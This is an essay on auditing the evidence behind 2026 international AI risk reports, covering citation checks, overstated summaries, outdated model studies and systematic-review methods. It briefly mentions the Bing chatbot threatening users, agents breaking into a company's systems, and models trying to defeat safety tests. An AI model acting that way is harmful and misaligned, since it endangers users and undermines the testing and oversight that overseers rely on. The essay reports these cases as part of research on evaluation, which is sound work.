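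The best way to tell whether a report cites its own contributors unusually often is to compare it with a systematic review on the same question by a team with no connection to the report. Suppose contributors wrote 8% of the works the report cites. That share is unremarkable if they also wrote 8% of the studies in the review, but if they wrote only 2%, the auditor should read the contributors' works that only the report cites and ask whether other studies could have supported the same sentences. A contributor's paper matters most when it is the only evidence for a main finding, because the person who judged the evidence also wrote it.

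The same check applies to organisations. UNESCO supplied three of the UN report's rapporteurs and published ten of the report's 386 reference entries, two of which are repeats. The UK AI Security Institute supplied nine of the safety report's secretariat staff, and three of the first 559 references are about its own testing methods and results. Both bodies publish a great deal on these subjects, which could by itself explain such small numbers.

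One citation in the Singapore report is a more striking example. The executive summary cites a single work, by Bucknall and colleagues, to support the claim that companies and countries often have a common interest in research on managing AI's risks. Ben Bucknall contributed to the Singapore report and is a chapter lead of the safety report. The summary also dates the work to 2005, presumably a slip for 2025. A reviewer from outside this circle might have asked for a second source and noticed the date.

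## Checking whether the cited studies support the claims

A source can be real, recent, peer-reviewed and independent and still not support the claim it is cited for, so the auditor has to open it and compare it with the claim. Because this is slow, the audit needs to work from a sample of claims. It also needs rules that would lead two people to the same verdict.

### Coding a sample of claims

1. List the factual statements in the executive summary and in any list of key developments. If a sentence makes two claims, enter them separately.
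2. Draw a random sample. Add any claim that governments seem likely to act on, but report the results for those additions separately.
3. Find the passage in the chapters that each statement summarises, and list the sources cited there.
4. Have someone who hasn't seen the statement open each source and note what its authors measured, on which people or AI systems, when, and with what result.
5. Have two coders separately compare those notes with the statement and choose a code.

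| Code | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Supporting | The source shows what the statement asserts, for the same group and with the same confidence |
| Partly supporting | The source shows something narrower, weaker or older |
| Not supporting | The source is about something else, or its authors found the opposite |
| Not checkable | The writers give no source, the link is dead, or the evidence is private |

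The auditor should code the claim as a whole as well as each source. If a claim has three references and one fully supports it, the claim is supported, even if the other two are irrelevant.

If 15 of 100 randomly chosen claims lack full support, the true share across the whole report is probably between 9% and 23%. That is precise enough to distinguish a careful report from a careless one, but not to rank two reports in which 12% and 16% of sampled claims lack full support.

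Medical researchers have long run similar checks on journal articles. They typically take a sample of references, obtain the cited papers and judge whether each one supports the claim it is cited for. Many researchers distinguish major errors, such as a source that contradicts the claim, from minor ones, such as a slightly wrong number. The results depend heavily on how strict the reviewers are, so an error rate from medicine would be a poor threshold for judging an AI report. It is fairer to have the same reviewers apply the same rules to two AI reports and compare the results.

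Some mismatches are visible from the reference list alone. These four are from the report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI:

| Statement | Cited source |
|---|---|
| Standard measures of countries' AI capacity leave out supportive surroundings and the building of human skills (p. 42) | Entry 291, the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 |
| Synthetic media make it harder to tell authentic content from generated content (p. 24) | Entry 120, a paper on how far code-writing models memorise their training data |
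| AI tools brought gains in education where teachers were well prepared (p. 21) | Entry 84, a 2017 article on the One Laptop per Child programme |
| Task-specific AI is easier to govern in high-stakes fields than general-purpose AI (p. 31) | Entry 179, a 2019 review of the politics of digital farming |

The first two citations probably have the wrong entry numbers. The panel cites the Convention correctly on p. 39, and on p. 35 it repeats the sentence about synthetic media almost word for word but cites entry 119, an article on harmful uses of generative AI. The citation of the laptop article may be a similar error, because entry 83 is a UNESCO publication on AI in education.

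The farming review is harder to explain that way. It appears twice in the list, and the panel cites the other entry on p. 21 for nearly the same point, so someone apparently meant to cite it. But the review dates from 2019, so it could hardly have compared task-specific tools with the general-purpose systems that governments worry about today.

These examples came from a search for oddities, so they can't be used to estimate the panel's overall error rate. The auditor should still record the likely cause of each error. A correction notice can fix a wrong number, but if the writers misread a source, they may have to change the claim.

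### From the chapter to the executive summary

Neither Clare and colleagues nor the UN panel put references in their executive summaries. Officials who read only the summaries can't see the sources or tell whether the wording differs from the chapters. The auditor can check the wording by comparing each summary with its chapters.

One of the most striking numbers in the 2026 safety report comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It appears three times:

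| Place | What the AI system found |
|---|---|
| Main text of the section on cyberattacks | 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had introduced, and some unintentional ones |
| Key information at the start of that section | 77% of vulnerabilities in real software, which put it in the top 5% of over 400 mostly human teams |
| Executive summary | 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software" |

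The organisers planted flaws in real programs and counted how many the AI systems found. They could calculate a percentage only because they knew how many they had planted. Nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws real software contains, so nobody could have measured the figure in the executive summary. A minister might reasonably take that figure to mean that AI can find three-quarters of the flaws in any program.

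The ranking in the key information also doesn't fit the main text. It describes a field of over 400 mostly human teams, but according to the main text, the competitors in the final used AI systems. Clare and colleagues may have merged two competitions. The auditor should look for the ranking in references 471 and 472, and check whether a single system found the 77% or all the finalists found it between them. Until then, the auditor should rate the support for the executive summary's version no higher than "partly supporting".

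Another claim, about attackers, is stated with more certainty in the key information and executive summary than in the main text. The main text says that analyses by AI developers "indicate" that groups linked to governments use AI to improve their cyber capabilities. The key information says there is "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored attackers do so. The executive summary states the claim as fact, without mentioning who found it.

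The claim is very probably true, because several companies have reported such cases. But "using AI" could mean anything from polishing a scam email to writing an attack program. In their table of threats, Clare and colleagues find only "indications" that AI meaningfully helps attackers steal data or develop attacks, and every source they quote on those two activities carries the asterisk that marks company work. They also state in the key information that nobody knows whether AI has made attacks more severe overall. The executive summary omits this and instead says it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

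The UN panel's summary has similar problems. On p. 9, the panel writes that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. On p. 33, it gives the share as roughly 60%, limits the claim to the United States, and compares 2018 with 1940. The panel also writes in the summary that AI-run laboratories increased the "speed" of materials discovery more than tenfold, but in the chapters it describes a tenfold increase in data throughput. A laboratory that collects ten times as much data doesn't necessarily discover ten times as many materials.

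Summarizing a claim can also make it more cautious. The panel writes in its summary that AI "may have reduced" the work of screening literature by roughly 60% in some settings, but in the chapter it writes that AI "can cut" the work by that much. Its only source for the claim is an article in the *Journal of Dentistry*.

For each claim, the auditor should record whether the number, the group it applies to, the degree of confidence, or the attribution differs from the cited study. If most changes make the findings sound stronger, whoever wrote the summary probably favoured striking sentences over exact ones.

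### Contrary studies and the cut-off date

A statement can match its source and still mislead if other researchers found the opposite. For each important claim, the auditor should look through later papers that cite the source, since failed replications and published criticisms usually cite the study they dispute. The auditor should also search for other studies of the question in neutral terms, because a search for "AI improves productivity" will mostly find studies that agree.

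The auditor should then find the date each contrary study first became public. If that date falls before the report's cut-off, the auditor should check whether the writers address the study's disagreement elsewhere in the report.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) shows how much a study's date matters. It reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, which found no significant difference on a core set of laboratory tasks between those who had help from AI models and those who didn't. The researchers registered their plan in advance and had the results judged independently, and they describe the trial as the largest public one of its kind. They ran it because AI models were outperforming experts on written biology tests, and few researchers had studied whether that ability helps people in a real laboratory.

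The trial came out in February 2026, after Clare and colleagues' December 2025 cut-off, so its absence from their report is not a coverage gap. Their main statement on the subject is that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. The trial wouldn't have changed that statement, which describes what the companies decided and why.

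The UN panel published in July, late enough to include the trial, but the trial isn't among its 386 entries. On p. 45, the panel writes that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for making and using engineered biological agents, but it doesn't name the studies. An auditor would have to code that statement "not checkable", even though the panel adds that the extent of the risk is poorly understood and lists the subject among those on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions.

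The trial doesn't prove the panel wrong. "No significant difference" means that chance could explain the observed difference, and a trial of this size can miss a real effect. Assuming two equal groups and a 10% success rate without AI, the 153-person trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if AI had raised the success rate to about 28%. The trial also tested only novices using models from mid-2025, and the result might differ for trained biologists or newer models.

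But the panel can no longer write "studies show" without qualification. A fairer version would be: "AI models outperform experts on some written tests of biology. In the largest public trial, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to novices' laboratory work, and the effect of newer models is uncertain." Governments would still have a reason to be careful, and they would know what kind of evidence is missing.

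### Old models and present-tense claims

An accurate citation can be out of date by the time the report appears. A study of a 2024 model, cited in a 2026 report for what AI "can" or "cannot" do, supports only a claim about AI in 2024.

*Frontier Lag*, the audit of academic papers that test AI in applied fields, measures how common this is. The audit searched OpenAlex for papers dated January 2022 to April 2026 that mention language models, found 112,303 candidates, and kept 18,574 that tested named models on tasks in areas such as medicine, law, education and programming. An AI model did most of the reading, and the authors checked samples of its work by hand.

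They compared models using an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, they took the best model the researchers had tested and subtracted its score from that of the best model publicly available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later, larger Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap grew by about four points a year. In papers from early 2026, the best model tested was still most often GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024.

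The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text state when the researchers ran their tests. For the rest, the authors assumed a date 180 days before publication. The median gap fell to 3.83 points when they assumed a full year instead, and rose to 14.84 when they assumed no delay. For the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52. Those papers aren't typical, because medical researchers give a test date far more often than researchers who study programming. An auditor who quotes the 10.45 figure should also quote the 3.52.

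In an estimated 52.5% of the papers, the conclusions in the abstract are about "AI" or language models in general rather than the models tested. A report writer who reads only the abstract may not learn that the researchers used an old or cheap model.

The gap also keeps growing after the test. According to a chart in the UN panel's report, the best models have gained about 15 points a year on the same index since April 2024. At that rate, a model that was 10 points behind when researchers tested it would be about 25 points behind if a report's writers cited the paper a year later.

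None of this shows that the papers' findings are wrong. *Frontier Lag* didn't repeat any tests with newer models, and it found no sign that papers with negative conclusions used older models than papers with positive ones. Large AI reports also often cite tests by companies and institutes. Those tests may involve newer models, so readers can infer little about them from the paper's sample.

For each claim about capabilities, the auditor should record the best model tested, the date of the test and the best model available at the report's cut-off. The auditor should then check whether the claim is positive or negative, because if an old model could do something, newer ones probably can too. The UN panel handles this well when it cites RE-Bench, the test of AI agents on machine learning research, and warns that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling" because AI has improved since.

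Claims about what AI can't do go out of date much faster. Clare and colleagues wrote in February that AI systems "cannot yet execute" cyberattacks autonomously, which fitted the evidence they had from 2025. But in September 2026, the UN panel published a brief on how agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into another company's systems, so it is now wrong to quote the February claim in the present tense. Similarly, the biology trial can't show that the models of late 2026 give novices no help.

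### The dispute over the UN panel's cyber example

A week after the UN report came out, flyingpenguin, a personal security blog, accused the panel of presenting a company's marketing as science. The post, *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, concerns a box on pp. 35–36 about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In the box, the panel describes how advanced models found old flaws in widely used software.

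The blogger has an obvious stake, having criticised Anthropic's claims about Mythos since April and complaining in the post that the panel didn't cite the blogger's own work. That is a reason to check the accusations, but not to dismiss them. Most can be compared with the panel's text:

| Accusation | What is in the UN report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The box rests entirely on entries 16, 17 and 72, from Anthropic and a partner | The box cites 17, 72 and 229. Entry 16, Anthropic's technical report, appears only on other pages | Partly right |
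| The evidence stops at Anthropic's launch on 7 April | Entry 72 is a Mozilla post from May, cited for bug fixes during the whole of April | Wrong |
| The panel left out the disagreement about these results | The box mentions no dispute, and the list contains none of the criticism that the blogger names | Right |
| People who read only the executive summary received the company's claims without context | The executive summary doesn't mention Mythos or the flaws it found | Wrong |

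The panel gives five examples of what the models achieved: flaws found in OpenBSD, FFmpeg, the Linux kernel and Firefox, and a score on a test called CyberGym. Only the Firefox example has a reference, a more basic fault that the blogger overlooked. The other four are "not checkable" as printed, although Anthropic's technical report is the obvious place to look. Entry 229 can't support them, because it is the first Key Update to the safety report, published six months before Mythos.

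Even the Firefox example contains an arithmetic discrepancy. The panel describes a "1,000% surge" in security fixes, from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, but those figures give an increase of between 1,310% and 2,015%. Mozilla is a better source than Anthropic here because it keeps the records of its own software, but flyingpenguin notes that Mozilla also took part in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to use the model for defence.

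The most important accusation is that the panel left out disagreement. According to the blog flyingpenguin, a group called AISLE reproduced Anthropic's showcase findings in April with eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. The blogger says that one of the models recovered the full attack method for the OpenBSD flaw at very little cost, and concludes that this disproves the panel's example.

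That conclusion goes too far. Even if a smaller model can reproduce the finding, the flaw is real and Mythos may have found it first. The result would instead undermine the idea that only the most advanced models can do such work. This would affect the policy the panel goes on to discuss, limiting access to these models, because such limits protect less if free models can do the same work.

Before accepting even this narrower point, the auditor should read AISLE's and Anthropic's accounts and compare the tasks. Searching an entire operating system for an unknown flaw is much harder than recognising one in a short piece of code that somebody has already picked out. The auditor also needs to know how often the smaller models reported flaws in sound code, and whether AISLE sells a competing product.

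The panel could have reported the dispute without settling it, since its mandate includes documenting disagreement. It could have written that Anthropic reported the findings and that AISLE claimed to have reproduced them with freely available models. It could also have drawn on the two British institutes' evaluations of Mythos.

The blogger also reports that the UN issued the executive summary in all six of its official languages but the full report only in English and French. If so, readers of the Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish summaries could read that over 60% of jobs are new, but the chapter with the information that this figure was for the United States was not available in those languages.

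## Using evidence synthesis methods in future reports

Evidence synthesis means finding, judging and combining studies by rules that others can repeat. A report team could adopt some of its methods in an afternoon, while others take a year or more. The best-known standard is PRISMA 2020, a checklist of 27 items that a systematic review should report, plus a diagram of how many records the reviewers dropped at each stage. It covers only reporting, so reviewers can complete all 27 items after a poor search, but their readers will be able to tell that the search was poor.

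Suppose the team behind the next AI risk assessment report wants to tell governments whether using AI weakens people's critical thinking. The steps below work through that question from start to finish. The figures are illustrative, except those for named reviews, which are real.

### The question and the protocol

"Does AI weaken critical thinking?" is too loose to search for. Reviewers usually make such a question precise by naming four things:

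- **Population:** people aged 16 or over.
- **Intervention:** using a chatbot for reading, writing or reasoning.
- **Comparison:** doing the same work without AI.
- **Outcome:** the score on a critical thinking test taken afterwards, without AI.

Defining the outcome needs the most care. A student may write a better essay with a chatbot but reason worse when they no longer have it, so a team that combined essay scores with later reasoning scores could reach opposite conclusions depending on how many of each it included.

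The team then writes a protocol with the question, search terms, inclusion rules and planned analysis, and posts it in a public registry before searching. This might take two people a week. Registering the protocol stops the team from quietly switching to a different outcome measure after seeing the results. If the tests show no effect but participants say they feel mentally lazier, the team can still report the feeling, and readers will see that it wasn't the planned measure.

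*Evaluation Cards* registered its review of 52 papers in advance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on testing language models and making them safe, offers its protocol on request. This is better than having no protocol, but outsiders have no public, dated copy to compare with the finished survey.

### A documented search

The next step is to turn the question into search terms:

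(chatbot\* OR "generative AI" OR "language model\*") AND ("critical thinking" OR reasoning) AND (trial\* OR experiment\* OR survey\*)

The asterisk matches any ending. For each database, the team saves the exact terms, the date and the number of results. *ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a set of guidelines for reviews that use AI, recommends testing the search on studies that it has to find. If specialists name 20 such studies and the search finds 17, its sensitivity is 85%, and the team should work out what the other three have in common. They may use the term "cognitive offloading", which means handing mental work to a tool, and adding it to the search might recover them.

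This test makes good use of the experts who write AI risk assessment reports. It uses their strong knowledge of the literature to check whether the search works, rather than to replace the search.

Publishing the details also lets outsiders find weaknesses, such as the misspelled search term in *AI Safety for Everyone*. Ulurmak and Kurban name 11 sources and supply their exact queries. They found 2,734 records in all and report 1,605 from Scopus and 892 from Web of Science, which they added after their original search. If the total includes both, the other nine sources supplied only 237 records, and the survey depends heavily on two indexes that contain few preprints.

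A trained librarian might need a week to search for evidence on one question. Even a good search misses documents that no database lists, so a public call for evidence also helps. IPBES, the international science panel on biodiversity, received 1,199 additional documents through an online call for its 2019 global assessment, according to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for a workshop on assessment methods. A similar call for an AI risk report could bring in police reports on AI fraud, or studies in languages that its writers can't read.

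### Double screening and the flow diagram

Suppose the search finds 1,400 records, including 300 duplicates. Two people separately read the remaining 1,100 titles and abstracts and keep anything that either of them thinks might qualify. If each would miss 10% of the eligible studies and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 1%. The real benefit is smaller, because both readers tend to misjudge the same confusing abstracts.

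This takes about 37 hours at one minute per record. Reading 85 full texts twice, at 15 minutes each, takes another 43 hours. So double screening takes about two working weeks for this question.

PRISMA's flow diagram then shows what happened to every record:

| Stage | Critical thinking (illustrative) | Ulurmak and Kurban |
|---|---|---|
| Records found | 1,400 | 2,734 |
| Duplicates removed | 300 | 527 |
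| Records screened | 1,100 | 2,207 |
| Full texts assessed | 85 | 389 |
| Rejected at full text | 67 | 16 |
| Studies included | 18 | 373 |

Ulurmak and Kurban rejected only 4% of the studies they read in full, while Hölbling and colleagues rejected 86% (42 of 49) in their review of AI persuasion. The difference probably comes from the inclusion rules. Ulurmak and Kurban accepted work on any of eight broad subjects, but Hölbling and colleagues accepted only experiments that compared AI with people. A low rejection rate is acceptable in a survey that maps a field, but it would be a warning sign in a review presented as a test of a specific effect.

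PRISMA also calls for a list of the studies that looked eligible but were left out, with the reason for each. In the example, 30 of the 67 rejected studies tested people only while they were using AI, 20 collected opinions, 12 had no comparison group and 5 measured something else. Anyone who notices a missing study can check the list for it. None of the four AI reports scored earlier on their disclosures includes such a list.

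Some AI reviews still don't have a second person independently screen the papers; Ulurmak and Kurban leave this to future updates. *Evaluation Cards* narrowed 748 candidate papers to 52, and two people then separately extracted and coded 730 recommendations from them. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.87 and 0.90 for the categories that allowed only one answer.

### Judging and combining the studies

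The team now has 18 studies and judges how much each study's design could have skewed its result. Ten are experiments that randomly assigned people to use AI or not. The other eight are surveys in which heavy AI users scored worse on critical thinking. The surveys can't show that AI use lowered the scores, because people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. For the experiments, the team checks how many participants dropped out, whether the graders knew who had used AI, and whether the researchers reported everything they measured.

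Company documents need separate treatment. Ulurmak and Kurban tracked 24 pieces of grey literature, including developers' system cards, separately from their main synthesis. They kept 11 for context and counted none towards the 373 studies. They point out that a system card can be authoritative about how a company tested its model without being independent evidence that the model is safer than others.

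A risk assessment report could list evidence from companies separately in each section with little extra work. In a section on criminals' use of AI, most of the evidence might end up in the company list. If so, the writers should keep it there and tell readers how little other evidence exists.

AI studies are often too different to combine. For example, one team tries each harmful request once and finds that a model complies 2.3% of the time. Another team tries each request 100 times and counts a success if the model complies at least once. If the attempts are independent, the second team will report a success rate of about 90% (1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰) for the same model, so averaging the two rates would be meaningless.

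Systematic reviewers don't have to combine results statistically, and Ulurmak and Kurban don't. For each attack on a model, they record the target, the number of attempts, the attacker's access and who judged success. If a paper omits these details, they draw a narrower conclusion from it. They also don't simply count the studies for and against a claim.

For critical thinking, six of the ten experiments used similar tests on the same day, so the team can combine their results. Suppose people who had used AI scored 0.20 standard deviations lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 lower to 0.05 higher. That would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The other four experiments tested people weeks later in very different ways, so the team describes their results in words.

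### Grading certainty

GRADE is a framework, first developed in medicine, for rating how sure readers can be of a finding. It has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised experiments starts at high and other evidence starts at low. Reviewers then consider five reasons for lowering the rating:

| Reason for doubt | Judgement on the six experiments | Change |
|---|---|---|
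| Risk of bias | Few dropouts, and graders didn't know who had used AI | None |
| Inconsistency | Results vary, but their margins of error overlap | None |
| Indirectness | Students used AI for one session, while governments care about years of use | Down one level |
| Imprecision | The interval includes no effect | Down one level |
| Publication bias | No sign of it, though six studies are too few to tell | None |

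The rating falls from high to low. The report could then state, "Using AI may slightly reduce people's critical thinking when they later work without it (low certainty)." By convention, reviewers write "may" for low certainty and "probably" for moderate. A minister would learn that the evidence is weak, and a research funder would see the need for a large study that follows people for longer.

GRADE rates the whole body of evidence for a finding. Even if all six experiments were excellent, the finding would still get a low rating because they were short and their combined result is imprecise. Once the team has judged the individual studies, two trained people might need a few days to rate each finding.

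### Harms that nobody has yet seen

Strict evidence standards can favour harms that are easy to study. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes this argument against politicians and researchers who want strong evidence before governments regulate AI. Casper also helped write the 2026 safety report, so the argument is not an outsider's attack on such reports.

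Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is already biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, such as the subtle prejudices that remain after developers train a model not to make openly offensive statements. A disaster may also follow a long run of good results. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and they write that this record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.

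Engineers had found damage to the shuttle's booster seals after earlier flights, so there was evidence of danger even though those flights had landed safely. A review team can include near misses, laboratory demonstrations and accident reports if its protocol allows them. If the protocol admits only studies of harm that has already happened, the review can miss warning signs like the seal damage.

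Catastrophic risks are also hard to rule out by testing. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* argues that safety researchers often have to show that something will not happen, even when an attacker or the model itself is trying to defeat the test. If a model behaves well in 99.9% of tests, the remaining 0.1% may matter most. No finite set of tests can cover everything people might do with a general-purpose model.

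Reviewers using GRADE would probably rate the certainty of most evidence on loss of control as very low, and hurried readers could mistake this for very low risk. The best way to prevent this mistake is to report the possible severity of the harm separately from the certainty of the evidence. The same ratings apply to reassuring claims as much as to warnings. If a company says its model is safe but has published only some of its tests, a reviewer should lower the certainty rating for that claim because of publication bias.

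Casper and colleagues mainly object to postponing rules that would produce more evidence, such as rules requiring companies to be more transparent. A systematic review doesn't require governments to wait. How much certainty to demand before acting depends on the downsides of acting and the harm from being wrong, and those are political judgements.

For a harm with little direct evidence, a scoping review is better than a full systematic review. The team still documents its search, but it catalogues the evidence without estimating an effect. For loss of control, the team could make a table with a row for each way people might lose control of AI and columns for theory, laboratory tests and real incidents. Empty cells would show readers where the team had looked and found no evidence.

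### Time, money and shorter reviews

The strongest practical objection is that full reviews are slow. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 195 reviews that took an average of 67.3 weeks from registration to publication, with an average of five authors each. It also cites an estimate of about $141,000 in staff costs per review. If the next safety report had 50 main findings and its team commissioned a review for each, staff costs would be about $7 million, and most of the reviews would arrive too late for a yearly report.

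These averages are longer than a review has to take, because many reviewers work part-time and publication can take months. Cruz and colleagues also cite work showing that an experienced team with good software can finish a review in two weeks.

A rapid review saves time through deliberate shortcuts. The team might search two databases instead of five, or have one person screen everything and a second person check a sample. The team will miss some studies this way, so it must state which shortcuts it took. In a review on critical thinking, dropping the surveys would make more sense than dropping the second screener, since surveys can't answer the question. If good reviews already exist, an umbrella review summarises those instead of the original studies.

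Living reviews are meant to keep conclusions from going out of date. The team repeats its search on a schedule, perhaps monthly, and adds any new studies. In the example, one new experiment with 1,000 participants could carry about four times the statistical weight of the six earlier ones combined. If it found no difference, the combined estimate would shrink from 0.20 standard deviations to about 0.04, and a report that still used the old figure would badly mislead readers.

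A living review needs staff for as long as it runs. It also needs a rule for when to redo the statistics, because testing again after every new study increases the chance of a false positive. New AI experiments may test much better models than earlier experiments did, so the team should record model versions and avoid counting a 2023 chatbot and a 2026 chatbot as the same treatment.

The safety report's Key Updates and the UN panel's thematic briefs would be natural places to publish such revisions. The briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. A brief based on a living review could come out quickly and still rely on studies the team had already screened and judged.

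### Using AI to screen studies

AI can reduce the cost of screening, and it has done very well in some tests. One AI system that Cruz and colleagues describe found 96.7% of eligible studies, compared with 81.7% for human reviewers, and was nearly as good as they were at rejecting irrelevant ones. In the example, where 18 of the 1,100 records are eligible, the system would miss about half a study on average and the human reviewers about three.

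Overall accuracy is a poor measure for this task because a program that rejected all 1,100 records would be 98% accurate but find no eligible studies. Cruz and colleagues cite a preregistered test in which GPT-4 seemed to match humans on some tasks, until the researchers corrected for chance agreement and for the rarity of eligible studies. In another evaluation, 18 language models cut one reviewer's workload by 33% to 93%, depending heavily on how the researchers worded the inclusion rules.

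Even a good screening result can leave a lot of uncertainty. Moghaddam and Alipour describe a policy review in which GPT-4 recommended excluding 41,742 of 43,480 articles. The estimated rate of wrongful exclusion was zero, but the margin of error ran up to 5%. If that 5% is a share of the excluded articles, as many as 2,087 of them could have been relevant, more than the 1,738 that GPT-4 kept. The researchers would have needed to check a larger sample of exclusions to rule this out.

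AI has performed less reliably at other steps:

| Task | Measured result | Cited by |
|---|---|---|
| Writing search terms | A specially trained model's searches had a median sensitivity of 85% | Moghaddam and Alipour |
| Listing a review's references from memory | GPT-4 invented 28.6% of those it gave, and Google's Bard 91.4% | Cruz and colleagues |
| Summarising research | Models were nearly five times as likely as people to generalise too broadly | Moghaddam and Alipour |

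Many of these tests used models that are now years old. Current models may do much better, but a report team should test this rather than assume it. The team can have two people screen 200 records, run its chosen model on the same records and publish the comparison.

Cruz and colleagues tested PARIS, which uses a group of AI agents to carry out a whole review. One trial, the closest real case to the critical thinking question, was about AI chatbots and university students' learning, and PARIS included 100 of 388 records. In that run and a second one, they found incomplete searches, totals that changed as one agent passed work to another, and human decisions that people had delegated or not recorded. PARIS fully supports eight of PRISMA's 27 items and partly supports 11. Only another AI agent has judged the quality of its reviews, so there is no evidence yet that they are as good as human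 ones.

In 2025, four organizations that set standards for reviews in several fields (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) issued a joint statement on AI. Cruz and colleagues cite it in support of keeping people accountable for the important decisions. Moghaddam and Alipour turn this principle into four conditions: the team must define the task narrowly, document the model's inputs and outputs, test the model against human work, and let people overrule it. They also want the protocol to include an appendix with the model's version, the prompts, the test and the rule for when to stop using the model.

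*PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) proposes a reporting checklist based on 888 papers about automating reviews. Of the papers about software products published since 2023, 38% reported no evaluation of the tool. Among 118 papers that gave language models only positive verdicts, 52% still mentioned a way the tool fell short of what the job required. *PRISMA-LLM* recommends more technical detail for more complex systems, and stronger testing when a mistake could change which studies a review includes. A simple chatbot that rejects papers unsupervised therefore needs stronger testing than a complex system that only removes duplicates.

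For now, a report team could reasonably use AI as the second screener, with a person reading every record on which the human and the AI disagree, plus a sample of those both rejected. People should still assign the GRADE ratings. The IPCC's background material says that AI can't assign confidence ratings and that better models won't change this. That may prove wrong, but governments would still need somebody who can defend the rating.

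### What the IPCC does instead

The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, has its authors choose and assess the literature themselves instead of running a systematic review for each finding. The AI reports' writers work in much the same way, but IPCC authors follow written rules.

**Grey literature.** The IPCC's procedures (2013) prioritize peer-reviewed work but allow reports from governments, companies and research institutes. Each chapter team must check the quality and validity of every source. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and blogs, social media and broadcasts are not acceptable. If a source isn't publicly available, reviewers can ask to see it, and the secretariat keeps a copy.

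An AI report shouldn't copy the IPCC's ban on blogs. The IPCC's rules might allow METR's randomised trial of programmers as an institute report but not as a blog post. The requirement to check and store every source would be more useful, especially for web pages that companies can change.

**Cut-off dates.** For a report on carbon removal due in 2027, the IPCC (2025) accepts literature up to the start of the review by governments and experts. According to an IPCC newsletter, journals must have accepted papers by that date. Earlier reports used two dates. For the first volume of the fifth assessment, authors had to submit papers by 31 July 2012 and have them accepted by 15 March 2013, according to the IPCC's *Cut-Off Dates for literature to be considered for AR5* (2012). An AI report could adapt the two-date system by setting one deadline for new preprints and a later one for replacing them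 with their reviewed versions.

IPCC authors must answer every comment from the external reviews, and the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies after governments accept the report. Two to four review editors per chapter check that authors have dealt with the comments properly. If AI risk reports adopted this process, readers could see which sources reviewers proposed and why authors accepted or refused them.

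Replying to every review comment takes considerable work. The three main volumes of the IPCC's sixth assessment together had 782 authors and received about 199,000 comments (IPCC, 2026), or about 254 per author. At five minutes per reply, each author would spend about 21 hours replying. An AI report's writers could manage that if somebody planned for it.

The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding by combining the strength of the evidence with how far the literature agrees. When it can estimate a probability, it uses fixed terms, such as "likely" for at least 66%. This method is quicker than GRADE and suits findings that rest on several kinds of evidence, but it depends more on judgement. Agreement can also mislead if many papers rely on the same measurements, as the AI reports do with METR's task lengths.

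Anyone can report an alleged error in an IPCC report to the IPCC secretariat. The IPCC corrects only mistakes that its authors could have avoided with the information they had, so nobody can use the process to add newer studies. If the people responsible can't agree, the IPCC publishes a notice that the passage is contested. The UN AI panel could use a similar process to correct the wrong entry numbers in its Preliminary Report.

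These rules haven't produced a balanced list of sources. According to the background material, the overwhelming majority of the sixth assessment's roughly 60,000 references are in English, and a source in another language needs an English summary or abstract. Case studies, grey literature and local experience are only a small part of the evidence. The preference for peer-reviewed work also makes it harder to include Indigenous knowledge, which is often oral. Published rules can therefore create bias, but outsiders can see them and argue about them.

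The IPCC is also slow. A report takes three to four years, and governments have failed at five consecutive meetings to agree on a timetable for the next set, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026). Negotiations between governments cause much of this delay, and an AI report could avoid them. But the two rounds of review alone normally last at least 14 weeks, longer than the UN AI panel had to write its entire Preliminary Report.

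### What to adopt first

The costs below are rough estimates, except for the price of a full review.

| When | What the team should do | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Publish the reference list as a data file, any written guidance on sources, the cut-off date with a definition of "published", and a page for corrections | A few days |
| Now | Keep a list of studies that writers considered and rejected, with a reason for each | A few minutes per study |
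| With extra staff | Run a documented search for each main finding, with a librarian's help and AI as second screener | One to three weeks per finding |
| With extra staff | Publish review comments and replies, and rate confidence in each main finding | Several weeks per report |
| For a few questions | Commission a full systematic review with GRADE ratings, and keep it up to date | About $141,000 each, plus updates |

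The team should tell reviewers before they comment that it will publish their remarks. Some company staff may then say less, so the team could publish each request to add or remove a source but let the reviewer withhold confidential details.

A question deserves a full review if the answer could change what governments do, existing studies disagree, and enough of them measure similar things. The effect of AI on young people's employment probably qualifies. Its effect on critical thinking might qualify once there are longer experiments. Whether AI helps novices make biological weapons is very important, but there are too few comparable trials, so a living scoping review would be more useful for now.

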